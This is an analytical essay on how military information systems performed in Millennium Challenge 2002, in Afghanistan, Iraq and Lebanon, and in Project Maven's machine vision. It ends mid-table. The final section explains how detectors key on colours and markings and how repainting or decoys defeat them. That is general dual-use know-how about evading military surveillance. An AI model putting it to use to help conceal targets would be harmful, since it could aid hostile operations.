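This requires a good model of the enemy, which the operational net assessment was supposed to supply. Staff combined information from several intelligence systems and arranged it by cause and effect, so that a planner could look up what would probably follow from a given action. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the experiment, said he had once imagined a "smart box" that would take in a problem and put out courses of action. The version in the game was much cruder, and people had compiled it by hand. The network was a supporting concept,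 a "collaborative information environment" that let commanders and staff talk, share documents and use chat rooms across many sites.

Millennium Challenge 2002 ran from July 24 to August 15, 2002, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people. It combined 42 computer models with real troops, ships and aircraft. About 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell played Blue. Ninety played Red, a Gulf country resembling Iran or Iraq where a rogue general controlled the south. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general who distrusted the new concepts, played the rogue general.

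Van Riper also had a reason to distrust the umpires. According to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), they had told him in a game the year before that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue had never found out where they were. The umpires had assumed that future sensors would have located the missiles. This time General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, promised publicly that Red would have free play and could win.

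### The attack on the fleet

The most detailed account from the Red side is *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a 21-page memorandum that Van Riper (2002) wrote just before the exercise ended. The Pentagon took eleven years to answer a request for it and released it in 2024 with some passages blacked out.

Blue began with a formal warning that its forces would use "all necessary means". A declaration dated July 25 then gave Van Riper's character eight demands to meet by 10 a.m. on July 27. According to Zenko, the last was surrender. Van Riper tried to open talks but failed both times. The United States had recently announced a policy of striking first against threats, an American fleet was already in the Gulf, and the deadline in effect showed him when to expect an attack, so he decided to strike first.

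Van Riper knew Blue could intercept radio and telephone calls, so couriers carried the most sensitive messages. Control towers signalled to aircraft with flashing lights. Red used phones only for routine or urgent matters, often in code. He also relied on general orders and on officers who had long known each other, so he could command without controlling every move. This looks very like Cebrowski's self-synchronisation, except that the shared understanding came from years of acquaintance instead of a network.

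On July 26 Red rehearsed with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, keeping them over land, and Blue did not react. The next day Red fired missiles from launchers on shore, commercial vessels and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, and sent boats packed with explosives toward the ships. The salvo overwhelmed Aegis, the radar and missile system that protects American fleets. Zenko puts the loss at 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. Van Riper told him it took five or perhaps ten minutes.

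Blue had some of the information it needed. An intelligence summary dated July 15 noted that Red's flights over water looked like practice for hitting a major American ship with air- and surface-launched missiles almost simultaneously. The net assessment database also described how Red avoided interception. Even so, some of the organisers' intelligence staff assumed that Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones once Blue had destroyed its main communications. Van Riper had to have them briefed in detail before they accepted that it would not.

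Cash described the same failure in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He could see both sides' plans, knew the attack was coming and watched Blue's staff miss it. He said of the net assessment, "obviously, it failed." He added that Bell had sensed what was coming, partly from talking to other commanders over the new network, but that the advice of Bell's staff did not match his instinct. This account suggests that Blue got some use from the network but none from the net assessment, the tool that was supposed to interpret the enemy.

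### The restart and the limits on Red

Kernan still had to carry out a landing with real troops, who were waiting at Fort Bragg, at Fort Irwin and off San Diego, so he told the umpires to refloat the fleet. They ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, they reached that figure by working backwards from the fewest ships Blue needed to continue.

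From the start, Red could not attack the American forces as they deployed to the Gulf, and it could launch ballistic missiles only at set times of day. Blue had weapons that did not yet exist, and it fired 117 naval interceptors at ballistic missiles during the exercise, 67 more than the Navy would have owned.

From July 29 the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent instructions to his chief of staff. The organisers told Red to switch on air-defence radars and "absorb" the expected strikes. If that didn't clear the way for the landing, they would turn the remaining defences off themselves. They also barred Red from shooting at the transport aircraft carrying Blue's troops and from using its chemical weapons. When Blue could not gather enough strength to take four islands, the organisers had Red surrender two of them. Van Riper gave up command and stayed on as an adviser.

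The organisers also supplied information that Blue's systems were supposed to find. Blue's sensors could not locate Van Riper's character, so the script gave Blue his position every day from August 5 until his planned death on August 9. Earlier, Bell had praised a planned raid on a terrorist group as a sign that the net assessment worked. Van Riper reports that the information behind the raid had come straight from the organisers, who later added it to the database, so anyone who checked afterwards would have found that the two matched.

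Blue's battle damage assessment also failed once. On July 30, Blue worried about long-range air-defence missiles along a transport route, apparently without realising that it had already destroyed them all. As a side effect, its operation that night cut civilians off from medical care, and some of them died in the game.

### Popular versions of the story

Many retellings are more dramatic than the documents. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* says speedboats on suicide missions sank all 19 ships and caused 20,000 casualties. Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* is more careful but implies that Red could never attack first after the restart. Tanji's *Preparing to Fail* quotes a report that puts the fleet at only 16 ships.

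| Popular version | What the documents show |
|---|---|
| Speedboats destroyed the fleet | Missiles seem to have done most of the damage, some of them fired from boats; Van Riper wrote that small boats had "minimal effects" |
| All 19 ships sank | Van Riper lists some ships as destroyed and others as out of action |
| The umpires refloated every ship | They left four destroyed |
| Red could never attack first after the restart | This rule applied at night, from 9 p.m. to 9 a.m.; Red faced other limits by day |
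| Van Riper walked out | He gave up command but stayed as an adviser |

A column published by the U.S. Naval Institute in October 2002, based on leaks, adds that Red's messengers rode motorcycles and that a code word in the call to prayer launched the attack. Van Riper's memorandum mentions neither detail, although one of them could be in a passage that is still secret.

Red attacked with speedboats and sent its orders by simple means, but it also had modern anti-ship missiles, advanced air defences and small submarines. The attack is good evidence that a force can coordinate modern weapons without modern communications, but not that cheap boats can beat a navy. Iran's real use of cheap naval weapons in 2026 is more informative on that question.

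### The organisers' reply

Kernan said Van Riper had treated an experiment like an exercise. In an experiment, the organisers have to reach certain events to study them, and using real troops and aircraft limits how long they can wait. The transport planes were available for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area with chemicals in a real war, the troops would have waited or gone elsewhere, but in the experiment they had no time to wait and were not allowed to land anywhere else.

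He also argued that the simulation had exaggerated the losses. The real ships had to stay in approved training lanes close to the coast, and the software placed their simulated counterparts just as close to Red's shore. The Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the ships' self-defence systems because the systems had started shooting at simulated airliners and merchant ships.

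These faults could have made a large difference, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Red fires 80 missiles and each defensive shot has a 90 per cent chance of stopping one. If the fleet is far enough away to shoot twice at every missile, on average fewer than one gets through (80 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8). If the fleet is so close that it has time for only 60 shots, on average it stops 54 and 26 get through.

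Van Riper's side checked the effect of one fault in the models, which had not allowed Blue to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience removed every hit by those missiles and recounted the losses. In his recount, Blue lost one ship fewer, because the cruiser *Antietam* survived. The check was useful, but it didn't correct for the fleet's position or the defences that the organisers had switched off, so nobody can say how many ships Blue would have lost in a fair simulation.

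The reply is a much weaker explanation of why Blue's staff failed to foresee the attack. Nothing in the software prevented them from understanding the July 15 summary. When a reporter put the Navy's excuse to him, Cash agreed that there had been modelling problems but asked why the staff had not anticipated the attack or acted to prevent it. He thought this was partly because the organisers had made the staff use the new tools without changing how they planned.

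### What a single game can prove

A single war game can show that an outcome is possible and reveal an unforeseen weakness, but it can't show how likely the outcome is, since an attack that works one time in five will sometimes work on the first try. Millennium Challenge also had no second Blue team using older methods against the same enemy, and such a team might have missed the attack too.

The result may also reflect Van Riper's unusual skill more than any deep fault in the concepts, as the Naval Institute's columnist suggested, adding that dictators tend to distrust brilliant generals. The columnist also thought a networked force should beat one that relies on couriers once the fighting is under way, because radio is so much faster. This is plausible, since couriers are better suited to a first strike planned days ahead than to a battle that changes by the hour. The game could have tested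 this, but within two days of the attack Van Riper could no longer respond as he chose.

Because of the scripting, the Blue victory is almost worthless as evidence for the concepts, while the Red victory is at least weak evidence against one of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test* (2002) quotes the commander of Blue's air forces, who reported major success with stealth aircraft against Red's air defences, but some of those defences had switched on their radars under orders. Joint Forces Command admitted in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that it had constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted".

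The failure of the net assessment looks more like people relying on a system beyond its limits than an enemy fooling it. Red hid its orders, but it flew its rehearsal in plain view, and Blue's analysts had described the training. The failure is only a mild case of brittleness, because the tool was new and unfinished and Bell didn't fully believe it.

### What changed afterwards

Joint Forces Command put forward only two of its four main concepts for approval: a permanent headquarters staff of about 55 people, which a commander could take over in a crisis, and a group to coordinate with civilian agencies. Kernan held back effects-based operations and the net assessment because they weren't ready, though he still expected effects-based operations to become American doctrine. Commanders quickly adopted some of the communications tools, including a $500,000 system that let a general aboard an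 aircraft plan with more than 400 people.

Officials mostly concluded that the concepts needed better technology. Myers recommended that the Pentagon's research agency develop tools for the net assessment, and he thought the whole force could carry out rapid decisive operations within the decade. Network-centric warfare lost little support. In 2005 Cebrowski, by then head of the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, wrote in the foreword to the office's publication *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare* that progress in Afghanistan and Iraq was "most encouraging". But in 2008 General James Mattis, who then led Joint Forces Command, told the command to stop using both the net assessment and the concept of effects-based operations.

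The game had more effect on how the military tests its plans. Bell called it a "eureka" moment for red teaming, the practice of having a group think and act like the enemy, and he estimates that he later set up at least 20 red teams. Joint Forces Command's credibility never recovered, according to *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015). Anderson and Dilegge both worked on red teams for the exercise and now use it to teach how not to run a war game.

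Spoils of War's *The US Military Rigged a War Game* compares the net assessment to Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's current programme to link its forces with the help of AI. The two have similar aims, but the current programme has much better tools. Kernan's staff had to assemble their database by hand. Modern software could have searched it in seconds and might well have flagged the July 15 summary, but someone would still have had to believe the warning and move the ships.

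## Afghanistan, Iraq and Lebanon, 2002–2011: was technology to blame?

In 2001 and 2003 the United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq, each within weeks, using precision weapons and a partly networked force of the kind Cebrowski had wanted. It then fought insurgents in both countries for years. In 2006 Israel, which had similar advantages, failed to defeat the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. Some soldiers blamed sensors and networks that had not worked as promised. Scholars have mostly looked at other causes, such as the skill of the troops, the number of vehicles an army uses and the strategy it chooses. The cause matters for AI because software that searches sensor data faster can make up for a shortage of analysts but not for a bad strategy.

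### Two quick victories

The Afghan campaign began on October 7, 2001, with almost no American troops on the ground. Small special forces teams joined the Northern Alliance, a group of Afghan militias already fighting the Taliban government, and used lasers, satellite positioning and radios to guide bombers to Taliban positions. The Taliban outnumbered the Alliance two to one, according to *Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan* (Kugler, 2007). But with American bombing, the Alliance took the main northern towns in about three weeks, and the Taliban abandoned Kabul, the capital, on November 13.

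A story from that autumn in MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004) could have come from one of Cebrowski's articles. A pilot flying in from Uzbekistan noticed flashes in the mountains, thought they might be truck headlights, and reported them to a soldier who ran a web page for the special forces teams. A team nearby went to look, found a convoy of Taliban fighters and asked by radio whether any bombers were in range. Within minutes, a Navy plane bombed the front and rear of the convoy, and a gunship then destroyed the trucks stuck between them.

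In March 2003 about 300,000 coalition troops invaded Iraq from Kuwait and took Baghdad, 500 kilometres away, in three weeks. During a blinding sandstorm, a radar plane detected a unit of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, moving near the Americans, and bombers attacked it with satellite-guided bombs that work in any visibility. Cebrowski pointed out that more than half of the flights took off without a target and received one in the air. The coalition made serious errors, such as shooting down a British and an American plane with Patriot air-defence batteries, but the campaign as a whole was a success for the new methods. The same sensors and networks were in use during the failures, so any explanation of those failures has to account for these victories.

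### Operation Anaconda

In January 2002, intelligence reports suggested that surviving Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters were gathering in the Shahikot Valley, near the Pakistani border. The valley is only five miles long and two and a half miles wide. The Americans watched it from the air, intercepted communications, used informers and sent special forces patrols. According to Kugler, early estimates ranged from 100 to 1,000 fighters. Planners gradually settled on 200 to 300 lightly armed fighters, most of them living in the villages and likely to run away or surrender.

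About 400 Afghan militiamen were to drive into the valley and push the enemy towards American infantry, who would land by helicopter and block the passes on the eastern side. The plan failed on the first morning, March 2. An American gunship mistook some of the militia's vehicles for the enemy and killed an American and two Afghans. The militiamen had also expected a long bombardment, but the pilots stopped after hitting about half of their 13 targets because someone had radioed that friendly troops were in danger. When enemy mortars opened fire, the militia turned back.

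That left the first 200 American infantrymen facing perhaps 700 to 1,000 fighters, who had dug in on the ridges with heavy machine guns and mortars. The villages were almost empty. *Anaconda*, a critique of how the armed services planned the battle, puts the enemy at five to ten times the expected number, though Kugler's figures imply two to five times. Major General Franklin Hagenbeck, who commanded the operation, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that only about half the intelligence had been right.

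Stephen Biddle, a political scientist who studied the Afghan campaign for the US Army War College, reports that the Americans pointed every available surveillance system at a battlefield of about ten kilometres by ten, but found fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions before troops ran into them. Overhanging rock hid some of the positions from above. The fighters could avoid the radio by sending runners, and those who moved in small groups dressed like the local herdsmen.

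Patchy surveillance does the most harm when planners don't know how patchy it is. Suppose sensors find 20 positions. Planners who assume the sensors detect nine in ten will expect about 22 positions, but if the sensors really detect four in ten, there are 50. An empty-looking valley was also weak evidence of a small force, because 200 well-hidden fighters would look much the same as 1,000. The first estimate was vague but included the right number, which the planners then persuaded themselves to reject.

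Eight Americans died and more than 50 were wounded. Seven of the eight died on or near the valley's highest peak, where a helicopter tried to land a reconnaissance team in front of waiting fighters. Many more might have died without air support. The infantry had come without artillery and relied instead on aircraft, which flew about 65 attack missions a day. At first, some requests took 25 to 45 minutes to approve, and some of the soldiers who directed the strikes had no equipment for measuring a target's exact position. By the third day, the local headquarters could allocate the flights itself. The Americans killed up to several hundred fighters, and the rest left the valley.

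So precision bombing worked at Anaconda once somebody had found the targets. In most cases the infantry found them, by coming under fire.

### Objective Peach

A year later, on April 2, 2003, an American battalion captured a bridge over the Euphrates about 30 kilometres south-west of Baghdad. The Army called the bridge Objective Peach and needed it for the final advance on the city. The battalion's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone, had about 1,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 14 Bradley fighting vehicles. His only warning was of a single Iraqi unit on its way from the airport, and accounts differ on whether he was told to expect a battalion or a brigade.

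The Iraqis attacked at about 3 a.m. on April 3. Marcone told MIT Technology Review that they had three brigades, with 25 to 30 tanks, 70 to 80 armoured carriers and 5,000 to 10,000 soldiers, and that "we got nothing until they slammed into us." *On Point*, the U.S. Army's official history of the invasion, describes a commando battalion and perhaps two brigades. By 5.30 a.m. Marcone's troops, with artillery and aircraft, had destroyed at least 15 tanks and 30 carriers, and the bridge was safe.

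American commanders in Qatar and Kuwait had 42 times the bandwidth of their predecessors in the 1991 Gulf War. They received more data from some sensors than they could process, and at times had to refuse more. But they had trouble passing it on to the front, because the microwave relays that carried images had to be stationary and in line of sight of each other, and the advancing units were moving too fast. When one brigade's intelligence staff stopped to put up the antenna and start a download, their computers would lock up for 10 to 12 hours. On three occasions, the enemy attacked vehicles that had stopped to receive intelligence. Walter Perry, a researcher at RAND, found that staff at headquarters from division level upwards were satisfied with their picture of the battle, while front-line commanders all complained about theirs.

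Faster links would not have solved everything. Before the advance on the bridge, the intelligence officer of Marcone's brigade compared maps from three higher headquarters and found that they put the same few Iraqi battalions in different places. On April 1 the corps headquarters received a radar report that its staff interpreted as a large column of Iraqi vehicles. They sent attack helicopters, which found no such column, and the Army's historians think there probably never was one. Within the same two days, the system gave no adequate warning of a real Iraqi force.

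Tisserand (2006), in *Network Centric Warfare Case Study*, argues that the network helped save the bridge. Marcone's tank had a screen for Blue Force Tracker, which showed the positions of friendly vehicles. He expected another brigade to pass through about four hours after he took the bridge. On the screen he saw the brigade leave its planned route and later turn back, worked out that it would not arrive before morning, and spread his companies out to defend the bridge overnight. Cebrowski's office sponsored the study and had an interest in a good result. But the story comes from Marcone, one of the network's harshest critics, which makes it more credible.

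Both accounts can be true. Blue Force Tracker sent only positions and short text messages by satellite, which takes little bandwidth and works on the move. It was in effect the Army's fallback, and became the main way of giving orders to some units that had lost every other link. Tracking friendly vehicles, which report their own positions, was also much easier than finding enemy vehicles with sensors.

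It is unclear how well the Iraqis hid. Marcone thought they had done nothing special to conceal their movements, which would put most of the blame on the network. The U.S. Army's historians credit them with considerable skill in protecting and moving their forces under American surveillance, and cite this attack as an example. The Americans also misled the Iraqis with several diversionary attacks on March 31. A map that Marcone's troops captured showed that the Iraqis expected the main advance to come from farther south, on the other side of the river.

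### Roadside bombs and jammers

From 2003, insurgents in Iraq planted homemade bombs beside roads and set many of them off by radio. The Congressional Research Service lists mobile phones, garage-door openers and toy remote controls among the triggers. The US military responded with jammers, which transmit noise on the trigger's frequency so that the bomb's receiver can't pick out the signal.

A jammer blocks only the frequencies it covers, and the insurgents kept finding others. A defence executive quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm* complained that they outstripped every countermeasure, especially the early Warlock jammers. Some American jammers also interfered with each other. Insurgents could avoid radio by setting off a bomb by hand through a wire, or by laying a rubber hose across the road so that the weight of a vehicle would push air through it and close a switch.

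The figures below come from *The Wilson Quarterly*, Atkinson's *There was a two-year learning curve* (2007) and StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2008), which is the weakest of the three.

| Date | Harm to American troops from the bombs | American countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2004 | About 2,000 wounded by May; more than 100 killed from January to June | Early Warlock jammers |
| May 2005 | More than 7,700 casualties in total | Several types of jammer, some of which jammed each other |
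| End of 2006 | Roughly twice the 2005 total | A special organisation with a $3.6 billion budget, then a more precise jammer, Warlock Duke |
| October 2008 | About one death for every 40 bombs | Reprogrammable jammers at about $77,000 each |

Shachtman (2011), in *The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War*, concludes that jammers eventually deprived the insurgents of their most potent weapon, the remote-controlled bomb. By then the Pentagon had bought more than 50,000 jammers for over $17 billion. That is about $340,000 each, more than four times the price StrategyPage gives, perhaps because the total includes development, installation and several generations of upgrades.

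It is harder to tell how many lives the jammers saved. The ratio of 40 bombs to each death suggests that something was working, but it could equally have been armour, searches, tip-offs or badly made bombs. A jammer can also succeed against one kind of bomb while the total danger grows. If insurgents plant 100 bombs, 80 of them with radio triggers, and jammers stop nine in ten of those 80, 28 bombs still work. If the insurgents then switch so that only 20 use radio, 82 will work, even though the jammers are as good as ever. A test of the jammer alone would miss most of that increase. Switching does have drawbacks for the insurgents, since a wire takes time to bury and leads searchers to the person at the other end.

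Atkinson, in *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces*, found that some Army officers were talking as early as 2003 about moving "left of boom", which meant breaking up the bomb-making cells before anyone planted a bomb. This required names and addresses, which mostly came from Iraqis who were willing to talk. The expensive equipment helped mainly with stopping the bombs, and less with finding the people behind them. Ukraine has since seen the same cycle of jamming and adaptation at a much faster pace.

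### Israel and Hezbollah

In July 2006 Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in a cross-border raid, and Israel went to war. For most of the next 34 days Israel relied on aircraft and artillery and sent few troops into Lebanon. Hezbollah fired rockets into northern Israel throughout, many of them short-range weapons that a small crew could hide and launch quickly. Israel began a large ground offensive just before the UN Security Council imposed a ceasefire, and the offensive ended without military gains.

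The Israeli government appointed a commission under a retired judge, Eliyahu Winograd, to find out what had gone wrong. In its final report, the Winograd Commission (2008) called the war a serious missed opportunity. Ynetnews reported Winograd's complaint that a few thousand men had held out for weeks against the strongest army in the Middle East, which had full control of the air and better technology. The commission blamed both politicians and the army, but put most of the blame on the army. According to Ynetnews' *Winograd*, the commission found serious flaws in the high command's preparation and decisions, above all in the ground forces, and thought commanders had put their troops' safety ahead of the mission.

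Matthews, who studied the war for the US Army, blames ideas more. Israeli commanders had adopted effects-based operations, the approach that Kernan held back after Millennium Challenge, and Systemic Operational Design, an Israeli planning theory. Matthews argues that they understood neither very well and depended almost entirely on air power. Their ground troops had spent years policing Gaza and the West Bank and had not trained to attack an enemy who defended prepared positions much as a regular army would.

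These findings fit together reasonably well. An army that thinks air strikes will be enough has less reason to train its infantry, and poorly trained infantry give the government more reason to hope that it can win from the air. Lambeth, who had studied the air war over Kosovo, later defended the air force and blamed leaders for setting goals beyond the means they were willing to use.

Israel's sensors didn't find enough of the small rocket launchers, which was a real technical limit. But the rockets kept landing, just as refugees had kept leaving Kosovo in 1999, so the leaders could see without sensors that the air campaign wasn't stopping the attacks. They still took weeks to choose between a large ground offensive and an early end to the war.

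### Was it the skill of the troops?

Biddle argues that skilled use of cover, dispersal and combined arms decides battles more than technology does. Combined arms means using infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft together so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. The Afghan campaign was a good test of this because American technology stayed much the same from battle to battle while the enemy's skill varied.

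In October 2001 Taliban fighters stood on ridge crests, where American observers could spot them from up to ten kilometres away, and the bombing destroyed them. By October 22 some were adapting by smearing their vehicles with mud. At Bai Beche on November 5, al-Qaeda fighters had trenches with overhead cover, many of which observers could not locate. South of Kandahar in December, fighters hid in culverts and burned-out vehicles, and nobody detected them until they opened fire. One counterattack got within 100 to 200 metres of American positions unseen. Bombing alone wasn't enough against such defenders. Biddle found that America's Afghan allies won where they were skilled enough to exploit the bombing, and that their attacks stalled elsewhere.

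Biddle accepts that American bombing was essential in 2001 but argues that the side it supported also needed competent infantry. This is his reply to the objection that air power clearly made the difference, since the Northern Alliance had fought the Taliban for years without winning. A more serious objection is that his argument would be circular if any force that survived bombing counted as skilled. He mostly avoids this by describing what the fighters did, such as digging in or staying off the radio, separately from how well they fared.

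His theory explains Anaconda very well and Lebanon nearly as well, since Israel's infantry was not ready to attack Hezbollah's prepared positions. At Objective Peach the Iraqis surprised well-trained troops, but they attacked in a mass and lost badly. Training also helped elsewhere in that campaign. Colonel Arnie Bray, whose brigade cleared the town of Samawah, had learned from exercises, including Millennium Challenge, that opponents seldom behave as expected. The theory explains less about roadside bombs, because a person who buries a bomb and leaves isn't trying to hold ground.

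### Did vehicles cut armies off from information?

In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) think mechanisation is the main reason states defeated insurgents less and less often in the twentieth century, after usually defeating them in the nineteenth. Soldiers who drive through villages from a distant base don't get to know people the way soldiers do when they march through and buy food there, so they find it harder to tell insurgents from civilians. As a result, they punish the wrong people and create new enemies.

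Lyall and Wilson collected data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that more mechanised armies, those with fewer soldiers per vehicle, were more likely to lose. So were occupying armies and those whose opponents had foreign support. Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004, the heavily mechanised 4th Infantry Division and the lighter 101st Airborne, and argued that the lighter one had learned more from local people. But the 4th was based around Saddam Hussein's home town of Tikrit and the 101st around Mosul, so the two faced different populations. The effect of mechanisation is also hard to isolate in the larger comparison, because armies acquired vehicles in the same century in which nationalism spread and colonial empires lost support at home.

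Later research has produced mixed results. In 2017, Jonathan Caverley and Todd Sechser also linked mechanised forces to longer and less successful campaigns. Mehrl's *Rage and the Machines* (2023) used new data for 1989 to 2016 and found no relation between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed, although an army that can't tell insurgents from civilians should kill more civilians. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* links American armoured units to fewer civilian casualties than units on foot or in lighter vehicles. It attributes this to soldiers behind armour being safer and having more time to decide whether to shoot.

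These results weaken the argument at one step but don't refute it, because a force can kill fewer civilians and still lose. An armoured unit, for example, could shoot carefully without learning who was planting the bombs.

Lyall and Wilson's explanation fits the roadside bombs best. The bombs made it dangerous to travel without armour, and heavier vehicles may have made it harder for troops to talk to the people who knew where the bombs were. The explanation doesn't fit the other three cases. The infantry at Anaconda had too little heavy equipment, tanks helped to save the bridge at Objective Peach, and Israel's troops did badly in Lebanon partly because they had trained to fight insurgents and faced a force closer to an army.

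The theory may also apply to sensors. Staff who watch a town through a drone's camera could lose touch with its people, as soldiers in a vehicle can. Lyall and Wilson counted vehicles, not cameras, so this is only an analogy.

### Or the wrong strategy?

Ivan Arreguín-Toft, another political scientist, argued in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's forces, while an indirect one aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight, as guerrillas do when they avoid battle and drag a war out. If both sides use the same kind of strategy, the stronger side usually wins because it has more resources. If they use different kinds, the war tends to last longer and the stronger side's public may lose patience. In his data on wars since 1800, the stronger side won 76 per cent of the time when the strategies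 matched and 37 per cent when they differed.

Anaconda and Objective Peach fit this pattern. In each, the weaker side fought a conventional battle, and the Americans won despite bad intelligence. The roadside bombs fit too, because the insurgents had given up on beating the US Army in battle and were trying to make the US unwilling to continue the occupation. Lebanon is harder to classify because Hezbollah defended fixed positions, which is direct, and fired rockets at towns, which is indirect. Opponents often mix the two, and strategies change during a war, so an analyst can easily pick the label that suits the result.

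The theory does explain how the same technology could bring a quick victory over Iraq's army and then years of trouble against insurgents, who presented far fewer targets that sensors could find and bombs could destroy.

### What better information could have changed

| Episode | Did the information systems fail? | What better information might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anaconda | Yes: surveillance missed most enemy positions and planners badly underestimated the enemy's numbers | The plan, the weapons the troops brought and probably the number of deaths |
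| Objective Peach | Yes: higher headquarters gave the battalion no adequate warning | Little, because the Americans won anyway; perhaps a great deal against a stronger enemy |
| Roadside bombs | Partly: jammers lagged behind new triggers, then largely defeated the radio-controlled ones | The number of casualties, and possibly the course of the insurgency |
| Lebanon | Partly: sensors could not find enough small rocket launchers | The number of rockets, but probably not Hezbollah's survival |

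Anaconda is the clearest case of brittleness. Surveillance that had worked well a few months earlier against men on ridge crests did badly against men under rocks, and the planners didn't notice the difference until the shooting started. At Objective Peach, the failure of the link to the front was obvious, so Marcone knew he was short of information and prepared for the worst, which made the failure less dangerous.

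The larger disappointments had political causes. Air power and networks helped to remove the Taliban in 2001, but they could not create a government that enough Afghans would fight for, and the Taliban returned to power in 2021. In Iraq, a perfect jammer would have saved many lives without settling how Sunnis, Shias and Kurds were to share the country. Israel could have destroyed more of Hezbollah's launchers, but better targeting from the air could not have removed the group's political party, foreign backers or large following.

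Technical and political failure partly overlap, because good information can serve a political aim. An army that knows who planted a bomb can arrest that person and leave the neighbours alone. Loren Thompson, a defence analyst interviewed by MIT Technology Review, doubted that networks were sensitive enough to deal with such enemies, because a network only moves information that somebody first has to obtain.

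Modern AI would probably have helped most in Qatar, where staff had to turn away data they couldn't process. It might also have reconciled the three conflicting maps. It would have done little for Marcone until someone fixed the relays, and it could not have found fighters under an overhang who never used a radio.

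## Machine vision and cheap ways to defeat it, 2017–2026

In April 2017 the Pentagon approved Project Maven, which was meant to use software to search drone video for objects. Analysts had been doing this by eye, and *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes a case in which five people watched video all day and still missed a lot. Software that finds objects in images, known as machine vision or computer vision, can now detect a person in a fraction of the time an analyst needs, but painted stripes may cause it to miss a truck.

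### How a detector learns

A computer receives an image as a grid of numbers that give the brightness and colour of each dot. A detector is a very long formula that turns those numbers into boxes, labels and scores, such as "truck, 0.92". The formula contains millions of adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program runs the formula on a picture that people have labelled, compares the result with the label, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After thousands of pictures, some parts of the formula respond to edges and patches of colour, and others to combinations of these, such as a row of wheels under a flat cargo bed.

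Image-recognition software learns to identify trucks from training pictures, not from a definition. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL in June 2026 that the algorithm learns which colours, patterns and textures go with which label. It will therefore use anything that often appears with trucks in the training pictures, even if it has nothing to do with being a truck. For Russian vehicles in Ukraine, obvious examples are forest-green paint and the letter Z that Russian troops put on them. A person would still recognise a pink truck without a Z, because people know how trucks are built and what they are for.

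The score measures how well the picture fits the patterns from training, and the software raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Developers can lower the threshold to catch more trucks, but this also produces more false alarms. A high score doesn't guarantee a correct label, because the software usually has to choose from a fixed list, and an unfamiliar object may resemble something on it. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote *Project Maven* (2026), gives an example in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026). Maven's first models, which came from civilian software that could recognise wedding cakes and bridal veils, labelled a cloud as a school bus.

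### Three meanings of "accurate"

Claims about accuracy are hard to compare because the word can mean several things. In a hypothetical example, a detector scans 10,000 objects, including 100 missile launchers. It finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other objects, so 90 of its 189 alerts are correct.

The manufacturer could truthfully call this detector 90 per cent accurate, because it finds nine launchers in ten. An analyst could truthfully say about 48 per cent, the share of its alerts that are correct. Counting every object the software sorted correctly, including the 9,801 it rightly ignored, gives 98.9 per cent.

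If the enemy adds 200 decoys that fool the detector half the time, only 90 of 289 alerts, or about 31 per cent, are real. Disguising the real launchers does more harm, because analysts can check a false alert but get no alert for a launcher that the detector misses. If the enemy also repaints the launchers so that the detector finds only 30 of them, 30 of 229 alerts are real, about 13 per cent, and the other 70 launchers go undetected.

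### Project Maven's record

Maven began when a colleague of Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, who wanted AI in the field by the end of 2017. Google supplied some of the early algorithms but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after its employees protested. Palantir then built the map display that became the Maven Smart System.

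Manson says in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose Somalia for an early trial partly because a failure there would attract little attention. The software analysed each video frame separately, so the mark on an object flickered when the software missed it in some frames. It also marked so many things that analysts soon stopped using it. Maven sent someone who understood the analysts' work to help them adjust the software. They had to decide, for example, whether to mark a person with a box or with a blob, which could hide a weapon. Opinions began to change when, during a live raid, the software detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts had seen.

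On another occasion, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view, which had taken the analyst 40 seconds. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. People tend to remember the cases in which the software did well, so we can't use such stories to judge how often it does. But this one shows that machine vision could prevent a civilian's death as well as cause one.

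The figures in the table come from Kraus, from *Point, click, destroy*, from Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* and from tests that became public in 2024.

| Setting | Reported result |
|---|---|
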